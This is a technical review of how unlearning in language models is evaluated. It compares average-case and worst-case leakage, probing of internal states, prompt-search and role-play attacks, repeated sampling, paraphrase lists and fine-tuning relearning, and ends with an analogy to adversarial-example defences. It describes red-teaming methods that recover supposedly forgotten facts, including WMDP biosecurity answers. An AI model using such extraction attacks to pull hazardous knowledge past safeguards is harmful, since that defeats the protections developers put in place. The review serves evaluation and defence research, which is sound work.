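CURE, Kim and colleagues' own method, filters a model's answers and leaves its weights unchanged. The original model drafts an answer, a search tool looks up the most relevant entries on a list of forbidden facts, and a small add-on checks the draft and rewrites it if it leaks any of them. This could count as perfect forgetting by the prompt-level definition, which considers only the final answer, but by Deeb and Roger's definition the model has forgotten nothing. Anyone who had the files could switch the add-on off.

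I don't think either verdict is wrong.

Forgetting can be judged for a company that keeps the model on its own servers or for one that publishes the weights. In the first case, CURE did better than the alternatives but did not meet its own stated definition of forgetting. In a test on TOFU with indirect questions, such as one about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books" in place of the author's name, RMU cut leaks by 6.7% from the original model's level, ECO by 11.2% and CURE by 69.2%. Nearly a third of the leaks therefore remained with CURE. The operator also has to keep a list of the facts it has promised to forget, which is an odd side effect for privacy requests.

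**A silent model whose internal states hold the fact.** Here the model's ordinary output doesn't reveal the fact, even without a filter. The last step of a language model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. If the internal state records the fact as a shift in some direction, and the last step turns that shift into an equal addition to every score, the shift has no effect on the output.

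*Do LLMs Really Forget?* makes this precise with two bounds for a single step of generation. The information that reaches the output is at most δ² times the variance of the shift, where δ measures how unevenly the shift moves the scores. The information in the internal state is at least ½ log(1 + s/n), where s is the strength of the signal along that direction and n is the variance of the noise. Only the first bound depends on δ, so when δ is small, little information reaches the output even though much can remain in the internal state.

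To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained a small decoder on each layer's internal states for part of the forget set and tested it on the rest. One question from MUSE's news articles asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The answer is 2005. Models unlearned with three different methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders reading a layer near the end of each model all produced 2005. A year close to 2005 is easy to guess, so this example is weak evidence on its own, but the researchers report substantial recovery across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

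A weaker probe can miss knowledge that remains in the model. Simple classifiers find little in models treated with RMU, while the trained decoders recover a good deal. A probe can also detect something other than the forgotten fact. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal states whether a text belonged to the forget set, and the classifiers succeeded even where forget quality looked good. This is evidence that a trace of the forget set remains, but perhaps not its content. A model trained not to answer certain questions has to recognise them, and that recognition alone could be enough for the classifier to succeed.

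**An attacker who supplies the fact.** Suppose the prompt gives the author's birth city and then asks where she was born. Any model that can use information in its prompt will answer correctly, including C. The maximum over all prompts is therefore close to 1 for any useful model, so no useful model can meet the prompt-level definition taken literally.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) give a less trivial form of this in *UnUnlearning*. In their example, a developer has perfectly removed the concept of a tiger from a model that still knows what cats are and what "big" and "striped" mean. A user can explain in the prompt that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can then reason about tigers. Removing "big" and "striped" as well would damage the model's knowledge of zebras. A model that never encountered tigers could also learn about them from the prompt, so no unlearning method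 can prevent this. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to block dangerous uses will also need to filter content. They argue from examples rather than measurements, and they explicitly exclude privacy from the argument.

Leaving it out seems right. Someone who types in a birth city learns nothing when the model repeats it, while someone who types in a few harmless definitions may get back a conclusion they could not have reached alone. The control does just as well in both cases, so neither is evidence against the unlearning, but the second is a reason not to rely on unlearning as the only safeguard.

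**An attacker with unlimited guesses.** The control names the city once in 500 answers. After about 2,300 answers, there is a 99% chance that it has named it at least once. B needs about 230 answers to reach the same point, and A, asked in its bad wording, needs two. With enough draws all three reach certainty, and so would a list of the world's cities. (The attacker also has to recognise the right answer, which the counts leave out.)

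Comparing with the control does not fully solve this. The gap between B and C grows from 0.018 at one draw to 0.70 at 127 draws, then shrinks to 0.01 at 2,300. With unlimited draws, an evaluator would find no difference between B and a model never trained on information about the author, so the number of draws also needs a limit.

Taken together, the cases call for a stated class of attackers, including what they may touch and how much they may spend, and a comparison with the control under the same attack. The order of the comparison matters. If we find each model's worst case separately and subtract, then a class that includes prompts stating the city gives nearly 1 for A and nearly 1 for C, and A passes with a gap of about zero. Subtracting first avoids this:

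max over attacks a in the class of [ℓ(M, a) − ℓ(C, a)] ≤ τ

Here ℓ(M, a) is the probability that attack a gets the fact out of model M. A prompt that states the city now produces no gap, since it works equally well on both models, but A's bad wording produces a gap of 0.948. B's worst gap is 0.018 when the attacker asks a question once and 0.61 when the attacker samples 64 answers to the same question.

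### The same models under ordinary and searched prompts

Two 2026 studies ran ordinary tests on unlearned models, then attacked the models with prompts that another language model wrote and refined. Neither study attacked a control, so the size of their results, though not the direction, is hard to interpret.

In *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can only send prompts. One model rewrites the question, a judge scores how much each reply reveals, and the best versions go back for another round. The attacker can send up to 4,220 prompts per question, enough to try all of A's wordings four times. A question counts as a success if any prompt works, so the score is a maximum over prompts and an average over facts. The table gives success rates in percent for the five methods tested on both benchmarks. "1,000 draws" means repeated sampling without refining the prompt.

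| Method | TOFU, ordinary | TOFU, 1,000 draws | TOFU, search | WMDP, ordinary | WMDP, 1,000 draws | WMDP, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| SimNPO | 2.00 | 45.25 | 60.00 | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 1.75 | 8.25 | 21 | 24 | 31 |
| "I don't know" (IDKNLL) | 0.50 | 3.25 | 22.00 | 32 | 66 | 93 |
| "I don't know" (IDKDPO) | 0.00 | 4.75 | 22.00 | 28 | 58 | 69 |

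NPO trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely than before, and SimNPO is a simplified version of it. The last two methods train the model to say that it does not know. The TOFU figures come from asking 400 questions of a model with about one billion parameters, and the WMDP figures come from asking 100 biosecurity questions of a model with eight billion.

On TOFU, SimNPO looks slightly better than NPO on ordinary questions but much worse under the search, which is the reversal between A and B in real models. On WMDP the two methods change places again. Rybak and colleagues also found that the methods looked alike on WMDP by other measures, including how quickly relearning restored the knowledge, so none of the tests that take less compute would have predicted the difference.

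The 93% figure needs more caution because the model writing the prompts is given the true answer and, on WMDP, the probability the target assigns to each option. It then has thousands of chances to find a wording that tips the target towards the right letter. A control model with no knowledge of biology, but whose guesses shifted with the wording, might also be tipped to the right letter fairly often. The search failed on most questions for SimNPO and gradient difference, so it does not succeed automatically, but a model that kept choosing the same letter would also resist it, whatever knowledge it had. In one published example, the refined prompt is about a different effect of the same genes, so a correct letter is weak evidence that the target can answer the original question.

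The TOFU results are more convincing, because the model has to write out the answer and the judge is strict. Even there, the prompt sometimes gives the target model part of the answer. The prompt-writing model is told not to include any part of the true answer, yet when the question was where an author grew up, one successful prompt mentioned her childhood in Karachi. The target model had already named Karachi in reply to the ordinary question, but the judge had not counted it. In that case the ordinary score was too low, and the searched prompt got credit for eliciting a fact it contained.

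In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, with two TOFU authors as the targets to be forgotten. The attacks used eight styles, such as role-play and claims of authority, and a second model refined the attacks that failed.

| Method | Forget quality (ordinary questions) | Attack success, average of eight styles | Attack success, best single style |
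|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 95.0% |

AltPO lowers the probability of the forgotten answer while training the model towards a plausible substitute. The model averaged 87.5% before any unlearning, so by this measure unlearning achieved very little. The averages can understate the worst case, because an attacker can choose a style, or try all eight on each question, and would then do at least as well as the last column.

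These numbers are far above those Rybak and colleagues found on the same benchmark. RMU was among the most resistant methods in their TOFU test, at 16.5%, and is the least resistant here, at 84.3%. The two studies used different models and forget sets, and they also counted leaks differently. REBEL counted only replies that gave the specific answer, while Gupta and colleagues count any reply that scores above 0.2 out of 1. When one of them checked ten replies by hand, without seeing the scores, he or she agreed with the judge on seven. In one of the disagreements, the judge gave 0.739 to a reply that invented an architect and a journalist as the parents of an author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. A control would make up parents in a similar way, and some of its inventions would presumably count as leaks too.

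Their main example has a related weakness. When a prompt cited academic purposes, the model unlearned with SimNPO gave Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City. This matches the reference answer exactly, but it is also what most people would guess from his name.

The plainest style of attack, which asked the question and requested a full factual answer, succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, nearly as often as the elaborate ones. This is so close to ordinary questioning that it suggests much of the gap in the table comes from what the two columns measure. Forget quality is not calculated from what the model writes, and here it rests on only 40 questions. The researchers also translated the questions into seven languages and found leaks in only 2.95% of replies, but they counted leaks by word overlap, which would miss a correct reply in another script unless they had translated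 it first.

Some recoveries need no control to interpret, because a model that had never seen the text would not write it by chance. When asked how Nikolai Abilov's parents had influenced his writing, the NPO model reproduced the 27-word reference answer word for word.

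## Standards between the average and the maximum

Some standards fall between the average, which gives A's one bad wording almost no weight, and the maximum, which gives it full weight. They limit the attacker to, for example, a set number of draws, a list of rewordings or some steps of fine-tuning, and judge the model by what leaks within that limit.

### Asking the same question many times

Suppose an attacker keeps asking for the author's birth city in the same wording. If a single answer leaks the city with probability p, the probability of at least one leak in k independently sampled answers is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table shows this probability for the three models.

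| Model and wording | 1 draw | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary wording | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| A, bad wording | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B, any wording | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| C (control), any wording | 0.002 | 0.18 | 0.86 |

After 1,000 draws, the control has an 86% chance of having named the city at least once, even though it has nothing to leak. Giving the right answer at least once therefore means little unless the attacker can tell which answer is right.

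An attacker can sometimes check whether an answer is correct, for example by trying a password on an account. But if the answer is a city, the attacker could check a list of cities just as well as the model's outputs. A correct answer is much stronger evidence that the model retains the information when a random guess is very unlikely to be right, as with a ten-digit phone number.

An attacker who can't check whether an answer is correct can still look for the most frequent one. Suppose there are 500 candidate cities and the wrong answers are spread evenly over them. In 1,000 answers, C names every city about twice, so the true one doesn't stand out. B names the true city about 20 times and each of the others about twice. One of the others may come up seven or eight times by chance, but the most frequent answer is almost certainly right. With 100 answers, this method mostly fails, because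 B names the true city only about twice and around eight wrong cities also come up at least twice. The 0.87 in the table therefore overstates what this attacker learns. Counting also gets harder if the wrong answers cluster, for example because the author's name suggests a particular country.

In practice nobody knows p, so an evaluator must estimate it. Scholten and colleagues propose four measures, each calculated from n sampled answers to one question and holding with a chosen level of confidence.

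The simplest bound applies when each answer either leaks or doesn't. The evaluator counts the leaks and calculates the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest leak probability reasonably compatible with that count. If none of 1,000 answers leaks, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.003. By the formula above, a leak probability that high gives a 26% chance of at least one leak in the next 100 answers.

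Their second measure handles partial leaks, such as word overlap with the true answer. It bounds the chance that an answer scores above a threshold x:

P(score > x) ≤ (share of sampled answers above x) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

Here α is the accepted chance of error. The bound is loose because it holds for every threshold at once. With 1,024 answers and α = 0.05, the second term is 0.038, so the bound can't go below that even if no answer scored above x. It therefore can't distinguish B's 0.02 from the control's 0.002.

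The other two measures bound the mean and the standard deviation of the score. The standard deviation matters because a mean of 0.2 could come from answers that each reveal a fifth of the secret, or from one answer in five that reveals all of it.

Scholten and colleagues applied the first measure to the model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter, counting an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. Under greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten. Under sampling, the upper bound on the leak probability was above 10% for 38% of the questions. This result is weaker than it sounds because the bound can be high even when no answer leaks. After 20 answers without a leak, the 95% bound is 14%. The study also had no control model that had not been trained on the books.

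"A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models" suggests a single score for quick checks during development, the mean plus twice the standard deviation. This score can mislead when answers either leak fully or not at all. A question that leaks every time scores 1, because its standard deviation is zero, but a question that leaks 20% of the time also scores 1 (0.2 + 2 × 0.4), and one that leaks half the time scores 1.5. The paper mainly uses the score on word overlap, which takes intermediate values. Anyone who applies it to yes-or-no leaks should also look at the mean separately.

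Their remedy is to make the model's answers less random, because if a model always gives the same wrong answer, asking again yields nothing new. During unlearning, they penalise entropy (the spread of the next-token probabilities) on forget-set questions and slightly reward it on retain-set questions. The decoder also switches to greedy decoding when the model is confident enough in its answer.

Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this reduces variety without removing the sensitive content, and that averaging leakage over single answers hides how the risk grows with repeated tries. The second objection fits the measure of the mean better than the Clopper–Pearson bound, which converts directly into a bound for k draws. Their own score, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers:

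leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

Each S lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much one answer reveals. If answers either leak or don't, leak@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ again. The estimate averages the maximum S over every possible group of k answers from 200 sampled for each question. This is less noisy than drawing k answers once, but still erratic for a single question. At k = 128, one leak in 200 answers gives an estimate of 0.64, and no leaks gives zero. Averaging over many questions makes the score more reliable.

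The table shows their results on TOFU with 20 authors to forget and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. A reply counts as a leak if a second model judges that it implies the true answer. The last column gives the same kind of score for the retain set, where higher is better.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
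| Control | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

BLUR-NPO is an unlearning method and has nothing to do with the BLUR benchmark. LoUK is another existing method, and RULE is their own.

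Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to forget, since leakage rises steeply with k. But the control's score also rises steeply, from 0.169 to 0.622, and the control was never trained on the authors to be forgotten. NPO scores 0.04 above the control at one draw and 0.12 above it at 128, while BLUR-NPO and LoUK score below it at every k. The table is good evidence that gradient difference and NPO leave some knowledge behind, but not that BLUR-NPO and LoUK do, though an average over questions could hide a few that still leak. NPO leaked slightly more with the entropy penalty than without it.

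The control's scores also show that its lucky answers are concentrated in certain questions. If every question had a leak probability of 0.169, the control would reach 0.77 at eight draws and almost exactly 1 at 128. *Unlearning That Lasts* points out that many TOFU questions need only a yes or a no, which would explain some of this. Lucky guesses also affect multiple-choice tests. Random guessing among four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries, so a rise in accuracy with k on WMDP is hard to interpret. Reisizadeh and colleagues also ran a more informative free-form version of WMDP, in which RMU still leaked more as k grew and NPO produced gibberish.

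The choice of k can change which method looks better. With one draw, LoUK leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO, but with 128 draws it leaks more.

RULE starts from a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning. In each round, it samples several answers to every forget-set question, adds the ones that leak to the forget set, and trains again. The usual methods instead train against one fixed version of the answer. RULE reaches 0.041 at 128 draws with no loss on the retain score.

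That is far below the control's 0.622, which is a problem if forgetting means behaving like the control. A model trained without any information about an author still gets some yes-or-no questions right. A model that almost never does must be avoiding the right answer. If it gives the opposite answer, anyone who knows how it was trained can work out the right one. It may instead decline or change the subject, which would be harmless.

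The TOFU test also used the same questions that RULE trained on. On MUSE's news articles, where RULE had to generate its own training questions, it still scored 0.68 at 128 draws, compared with 0.94 for NPO and 0.79 for BLUR-NPO. Its retain score there fell from 0.32 before unlearning to 0.20. The benchmarks differ in other ways, including scoring, but the contrast suggests that much of RULE's success on TOFU depends on training on the test questions.

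Leakage under repeated sampling also depends on two decoding settings. Temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. Top-p limits sampling to the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to at least p. On TOFU, leakage barely grew with the number of samples, k, when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1, but it grew clearly at a top-p of 1 and a temperature of 0.2. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.3, a top-p of 0.2 discards all the others, so the model picks that token every time. A company that hosts its model can fix top-p at a low value, but anyone who has the weights can raise it.

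A low score on any of these measures applies only to the questions, settings and number of draws tested. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse only fixed inputs. In an ordinary wording, A leaks less than the control at every k, so no amount of sampling with that wording would reveal the bad wording.

### The worst of a fixed set of rewordings

To catch failures like A's, an evaluator has to vary the question. *Unlearning That Lasts* does this with a list of rewordings and counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on all of them.

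The test uses 100 questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. The answers are specific names, dates and places that the tested model learned in its original training. Three small language models each write five paraphrases of every question, for a total of 15. The tested model receives each paraphrase once alone and once after three retain-set questions with their answers, which encourage it to answer instead of refusing. Another language model judges whether each reply is correct. The score is the percentage of facts that at least one prompt recovers, so it is a maximum over prompts and an average over facts.

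Compared with asking each question once, this raised measured accuracy by 31% for the original model and by up to 43% for unlearned models. On RWKU, the celebrity benchmark, nine paraphrases raised accuracy by 17% for the original model and by 6% to 28% for the unlearned models. Asking a question once therefore underestimates what these models know, even before unlearning, and part of the increase is what any model gains from more attempts.

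Guessing matters more as the list of prompts gets longer. With 15 independent guesses at a yes-or-no question, a control is practically certain to be right at least once, which is why the new dataset avoids such questions. Even with only a 1% chance of guessing correctly on each prompt, a control would have a 26% chance of at least one correct answer in 30 prompts. As with WMDP, there is no control to compare with.

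The paper also proposes an unlearning method, JensUn, which trains the model to reply "No idea" to forget-set questions. Many methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's output is from a target. JensUn uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and can't exceed a fixed limit. The gradients of the two divergences differ most at the start of training. If the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.001, the gradient on the token scores has a total size of about 2 with KL and about 0.007 with JensUn. The smaller early gradients give the retain-set part of the training time to protect the model's other abilities.

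In the 15-paraphrase test, JensUn reduced the share of facts the model knew from 76% to 0%. Gradient difference reduced it to 2% but did much more damage to the quality of the model's replies. In a comparison where 0.5 means the replies are as good as the original model's, JensUn scored 0.48 and gradient difference 0.22.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, then showed that paraphrases had missed a great deal. It used three kinds of question about the same 25 facts to test models trained to forget the Challenger disaster. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. An indirect question asks the same about "the disaster of January 1986". A reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks which shuttle it was. Each question has 15 variants, and the table gives the percentage of facts that at least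 one variant recovered.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 92 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

PDU treats unlearning as an optimisation problem with constraints, and JensUn++ is the team's revision of JensUn.

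RMU's result is the most striking. The model seems to have lost all but one of the 25 facts when asked direct questions, but adding indirect questions shows that it still knows 20. The high figures for NPO and PDU need more caution because they come almost entirely from reverse questions. A model that answers "Challenger" still remembers the disaster, but it hasn't revealed the 73 seconds, which the question supplied. That difference could matter a lot for a privacy request.

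Peleg and colleagues then trained the same methods on both direct and reverse questions. NPO's last column fell from 96% to 12%, PDU's from 92% to 36%, and JensUn's from 12% to 0%, while RMU's stayed at 100%. The gains were smaller on the indirect questions, which none of the methods trained on. PDU's second column fell only from 24% to 20%. These figures cover one topic and one three-billion-parameter model, and each fact accounts for four percentage points.

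The worst result on a fixed list is a lower bound on the true worst case, and for A it can be far below it. A list of 15 paraphrases picked at random from A's 1,000 wordings would include the bad one 1.5% of the time. With one sampled answer per paraphrase, A would pass the test about 97% of the time, the same as the control, and B would pass 74% of the time.

Percentiles, even the 99.9th, have the same limitation. Paraphrases written by a language model may be even less likely than random picks to include an odd wording, because such models tend to write ordinary ones. Searching for prompts, as in the attacks on SimNPO and RMU above, can find wordings that no fixed list contains, but it loses the list's main advantage, that every laboratory runs the same test.

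### Leakage against the attacker's cost

Instead of choosing one level of effort, an evaluator can measure leakage at many. For a model M, let

Rec(M, c) = max of ℓ(M, a) over all attacks a that cost at most c

A recovery curve plots the leakage an attacker can achieve against the attacker's budget c. The curve never falls as c grows, since an attacker with a larger budget can still use the attacks that need a smaller one. A standard might require the curve to stay within τ of the control's up to some budget, or report the budget at which leakage first reaches, say, one half.

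Suppose the attacker can't check answers, so the attack succeeds only if it singles out the true city. For B, the most frequent answer across about 1,000 queries is almost always right. For A, the attacker can ask each wording three times and look for one that gives the same city every time. The bad wording does so with probability 0.86, while an ordinary wording does so by chance about once in 250,000 tries. The full search takes 3,000 queries, about three times as many as B needs. With only 1,000 queries, it would cover a third of the wordings and succeed about 29% of the time. Against C, neither method does better than guessing.

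For someone with the weights, most of the effort of recovering facts goes into fine-tuning, and models that look alike beforehand can differ widely after a little of it. *Unlearning That Lasts* reports the share of facts recovered by its full set of prompts before and after fine-tuning the unlearned models on either the retain set or data unrelated to the five events.

| Method (200 unlearning steps) | Before fine-tuning | After unrelated data | After retain-set data |
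|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% | 23% |

None of the fine-tuning data contained the forgotten facts, so the recovered answers must have come mostly from the weights. With 400 unlearning steps instead of 200, JensUn's last figure fell from 23% to 3%. In a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned a JensUn model on the forget-set questions for two of the five events. Recovery on the other three events was 5% after 200 fine-tuning steps and 15% after 1,000, and it was still rising.

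The effort needed for an attack also depends on what the attacker has. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) limited the relearning data to the size of the forget set. Recovery was fastest with the forget set itself, where recovered facts are hard to tell from newly learned ones, and slower with retain-set or unrelated data. Prompt attacks, jailbreaks and lower-precision weights all failed on models whose general performance had collapsed, but fine-tuning could still restore some of those models. A curve that counts only prompts would be flat for such a model and would not show the recovery.

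Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, reduce the relearning curve to one number. They retrain the unlearned model on the forget set and, after each step, measure its excess error, which is its error minus that of a model fully trained on the same data. They add these up, so the total is larger when relearning is slower. An excess error that starts at 0.8 adds up to 1.6 if it halves with each step, and to 8 if it shrinks by a tenth with each step.

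They prove an upper limit on this delay:

delay ≤ (λ₁ / λ_d) × (starting loss − lowest loss)

Here λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss on the forget set. Their ratio λ₁/λ_d, the condition number, is large when the loss is shaped like a long, narrow valley, which gradient descent crosses slowly. The result follows because, with a suitable step size, each step removes at least a fraction λ_d/λ₁ of the excess loss, so the excess loss summed over all steps is at most the starting excess multiplied by λ₁/λ_d.

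The proof assumes a convex loss, meaning one with a single basin, and an attacker who uses plain gradient descent with a particular step size. It also assumes that training always reaches the same optimum and that the condition number falls along the way. Neural networks don't have convex losses. When a network has far more weights than data, the loss has no curvature in some directions, so the condition number is infinite and the limit rules nothing out.

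Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem gives only an upper bound on how long relearning takes. A developer needs a lower bound that holds for every attacker.

Tran and Woo's experiments used image models. On image classifiers, their method, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with random noise in the weights, had a long delay and kept accuracy close to that of a retrained model. For an image generator, they had to switch to Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and adding the full method to two existing techniques shortened the delay, from 538 to 517 for one and from 530 to 507 for the other. Tran and Woo attribute this to the optimiser. If they are right, the measure depends on the attacker's choice of training algorithm, and a worst-case version would have to take the shortest delay over all such algorithms.

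A long delay can also mean that the model is damaged. One competing method had long delays in the classification tests, but its accuracy on the retain set was 57%, compared with 93% for the retrained model. The definition does not control for this, so a model that has become slow to learn anything scores well.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, do get a bound in the direction a developer needs. They start from the margin, the log-probability of the right token minus that of the most likely wrong token. They measure it at the position in each answer where the model is least certain, average over the forget set, and subtract the control's average to obtain Δ. If Δ is positive, the unlearned model still favours the right answers more than the control does.

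They measured Δ for 14 unlearning methods on three sizes of Llama model, and it was positive in 41 of the 42 cases. They think this happens because many unlearning losses stop lowering the right token's probability once it is small, while training on the retain set keeps raising the probability of related text and, with it, the forgotten answer. Their remedy, Margin Calibration, adds a term that keeps reducing the margin as long as it is above the control's.

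If an attacker fine-tunes the model for N steps, and no step changes the weights by more than s, then

Δ after ≤ Δ before + N × (G × s + ½ × L × s²) + c

G is the steepest rate at which the margin can change as the weights change, L measures how fast that rate can change, and c is a small correction, below 0.1 in the paper's setting. After Margin Calibration, the average Δ on the smallest model was −30.8, so if the term in brackets is 0.1, any such attacker would need more than 300 steps to bring it back to the control's level.

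The guarantee covers every attack of this kind, including adaptive ones, as long as the steps are bounded and the weights stay inside a fixed region. G and L are the largest values in that region, which makes the bound very loose. In monitored attacks, the bound was one to two orders of magnitude above the observed value. Yin and colleagues therefore rely mainly on measurement. They fine-tuned each model on 20 forget-set examples and measured how much its replies on the rest of the forget set overlapped with the true answers. The average overlap was 0.41 without Margin Calibration and 0.18 with it. For budgets of 1 to 100 examples, no model with Margin Calibration exceeded 0.33. An adaptive attack that directly increased the margin did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

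Margin Calibration lowered TOFU's utility score from 0.27 to 0.11, with the same evaluator used for both scores, though general knowledge on MMLU changed by at most 0.03 for 11 of the 14 methods on the two larger models. Its Δ of −30.8 is also far below the control. The right token's probability relative to its strongest rival is more than ten trillion times lower than in a model that never saw the answer. Membership tests can detect suppression this strong. On MUSE's news articles, the tests' average distance from chance rose from 0.028 to 0.228 after Margin Calibration, so it became easier to tell which texts the models had been made to forget, even though they no longer gave the answers.

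The bound also applies only to changes in the weights, so it doesn't cover an attacker who finds a better prompt instead. Because it limits an average over the forget set, it doesn't protect any particular fact. If an attacker fully recovered one of TOFU's 400 forgotten answers, moving its Δ from −30.8 to +10, the average would rise by only 0.1.

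## The analogy with adversarial examples

The gap between average-case and worst-case performance is older than language model unlearning. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues made a neural network mislabel pictures it had labelled correctly by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. An input built to make a model err is called an adversarial example. Unlearned models fail in a similar way, doing well on ordinary questions and badly on questions that someone has searched for to make them fail. The comparison is discouraging, because a decade of work on the image problem produced few lasting defences.

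### Clean and robust accuracy

A computer stores an image as a grid of brightness values, usually from 0 to 255. In the standard version of the problem, an attacker may change every value by at most a small bound ε, often 8. Let x be an image, y its true label, f the classifier and δ the attacker's change. Then

clean accuracy = share of test images with f(x) = y

robust accuracy = share of test images with f(x + δ) = y for every δ within the bound

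Clean accuracy is an average-case measure. Robust accuracy takes the worst case over the allowed changes to each image, including no change, so it cannot exceed clean accuracy. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that robust accuracy is still an average over images. A classifier with 90% robust accuracy may fail on the same tenth of its images every time. REBEL's success rates combine a maximum and an average in the same way.

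Model A from the birth-city example is like a classifier with high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy. The 1,000 wordings correspond to the permitted versions of a picture.

The standard way to train for robust accuracy comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They choose the weights θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

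where S is the set of permitted changes, L is the loss (a measure of how wrong the classifier is) and E is the average over images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's. Ordinary training has the same form without the maximum.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it. They start from a random permitted change, repeatedly adjust the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and trim any change that exceeds the bound. When they ran this from 100,000 starting points for a handful of images, the final losses were all close together. They took this as evidence that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better, and compared the assumption that attackers rely on gradients to the limits on computing time that cryptographers place on an adversary.

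On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, their network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% against an attack that adjusted each image once, 50.0% with seven adjustments and 45.8% with twenty. The last figure is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it further. The same kind of network reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered that accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

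Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attackers are present. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a calculation in which one robust classifier beats an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. The choice between A and B depended on a similar threshold, since the two models leak equally often when 2% of questions use A's bad wording.

### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

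Most published defences against adversarial examples looked good in their designers' own tests. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. The designers of all nine had claimed, without proof, that their defences were robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient that attacks follow, so the usual attacks missed errors that were still there. Some of these defences cleaned up each image with a step that has no usable gradient, and others added randomness.

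Athalye and colleagues designed attacks to get around each obstacle, within the limits that the defences' designers had set. The attacks broke six of the seven defences completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partly. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on spoiled gradients, kept an accuracy of 47%, close to the figure its designers had reported.

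By 2020 most designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but these tests often missed serious weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and got past every one. Most added no robustness at all. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated.

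This kept happening partly because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. The order in which they act also helps explain it. Gilmer and colleagues note that if the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them. The compilers of a public unlearning benchmark are like an attacker who commits first, because they fix their questions before any developer starts work.

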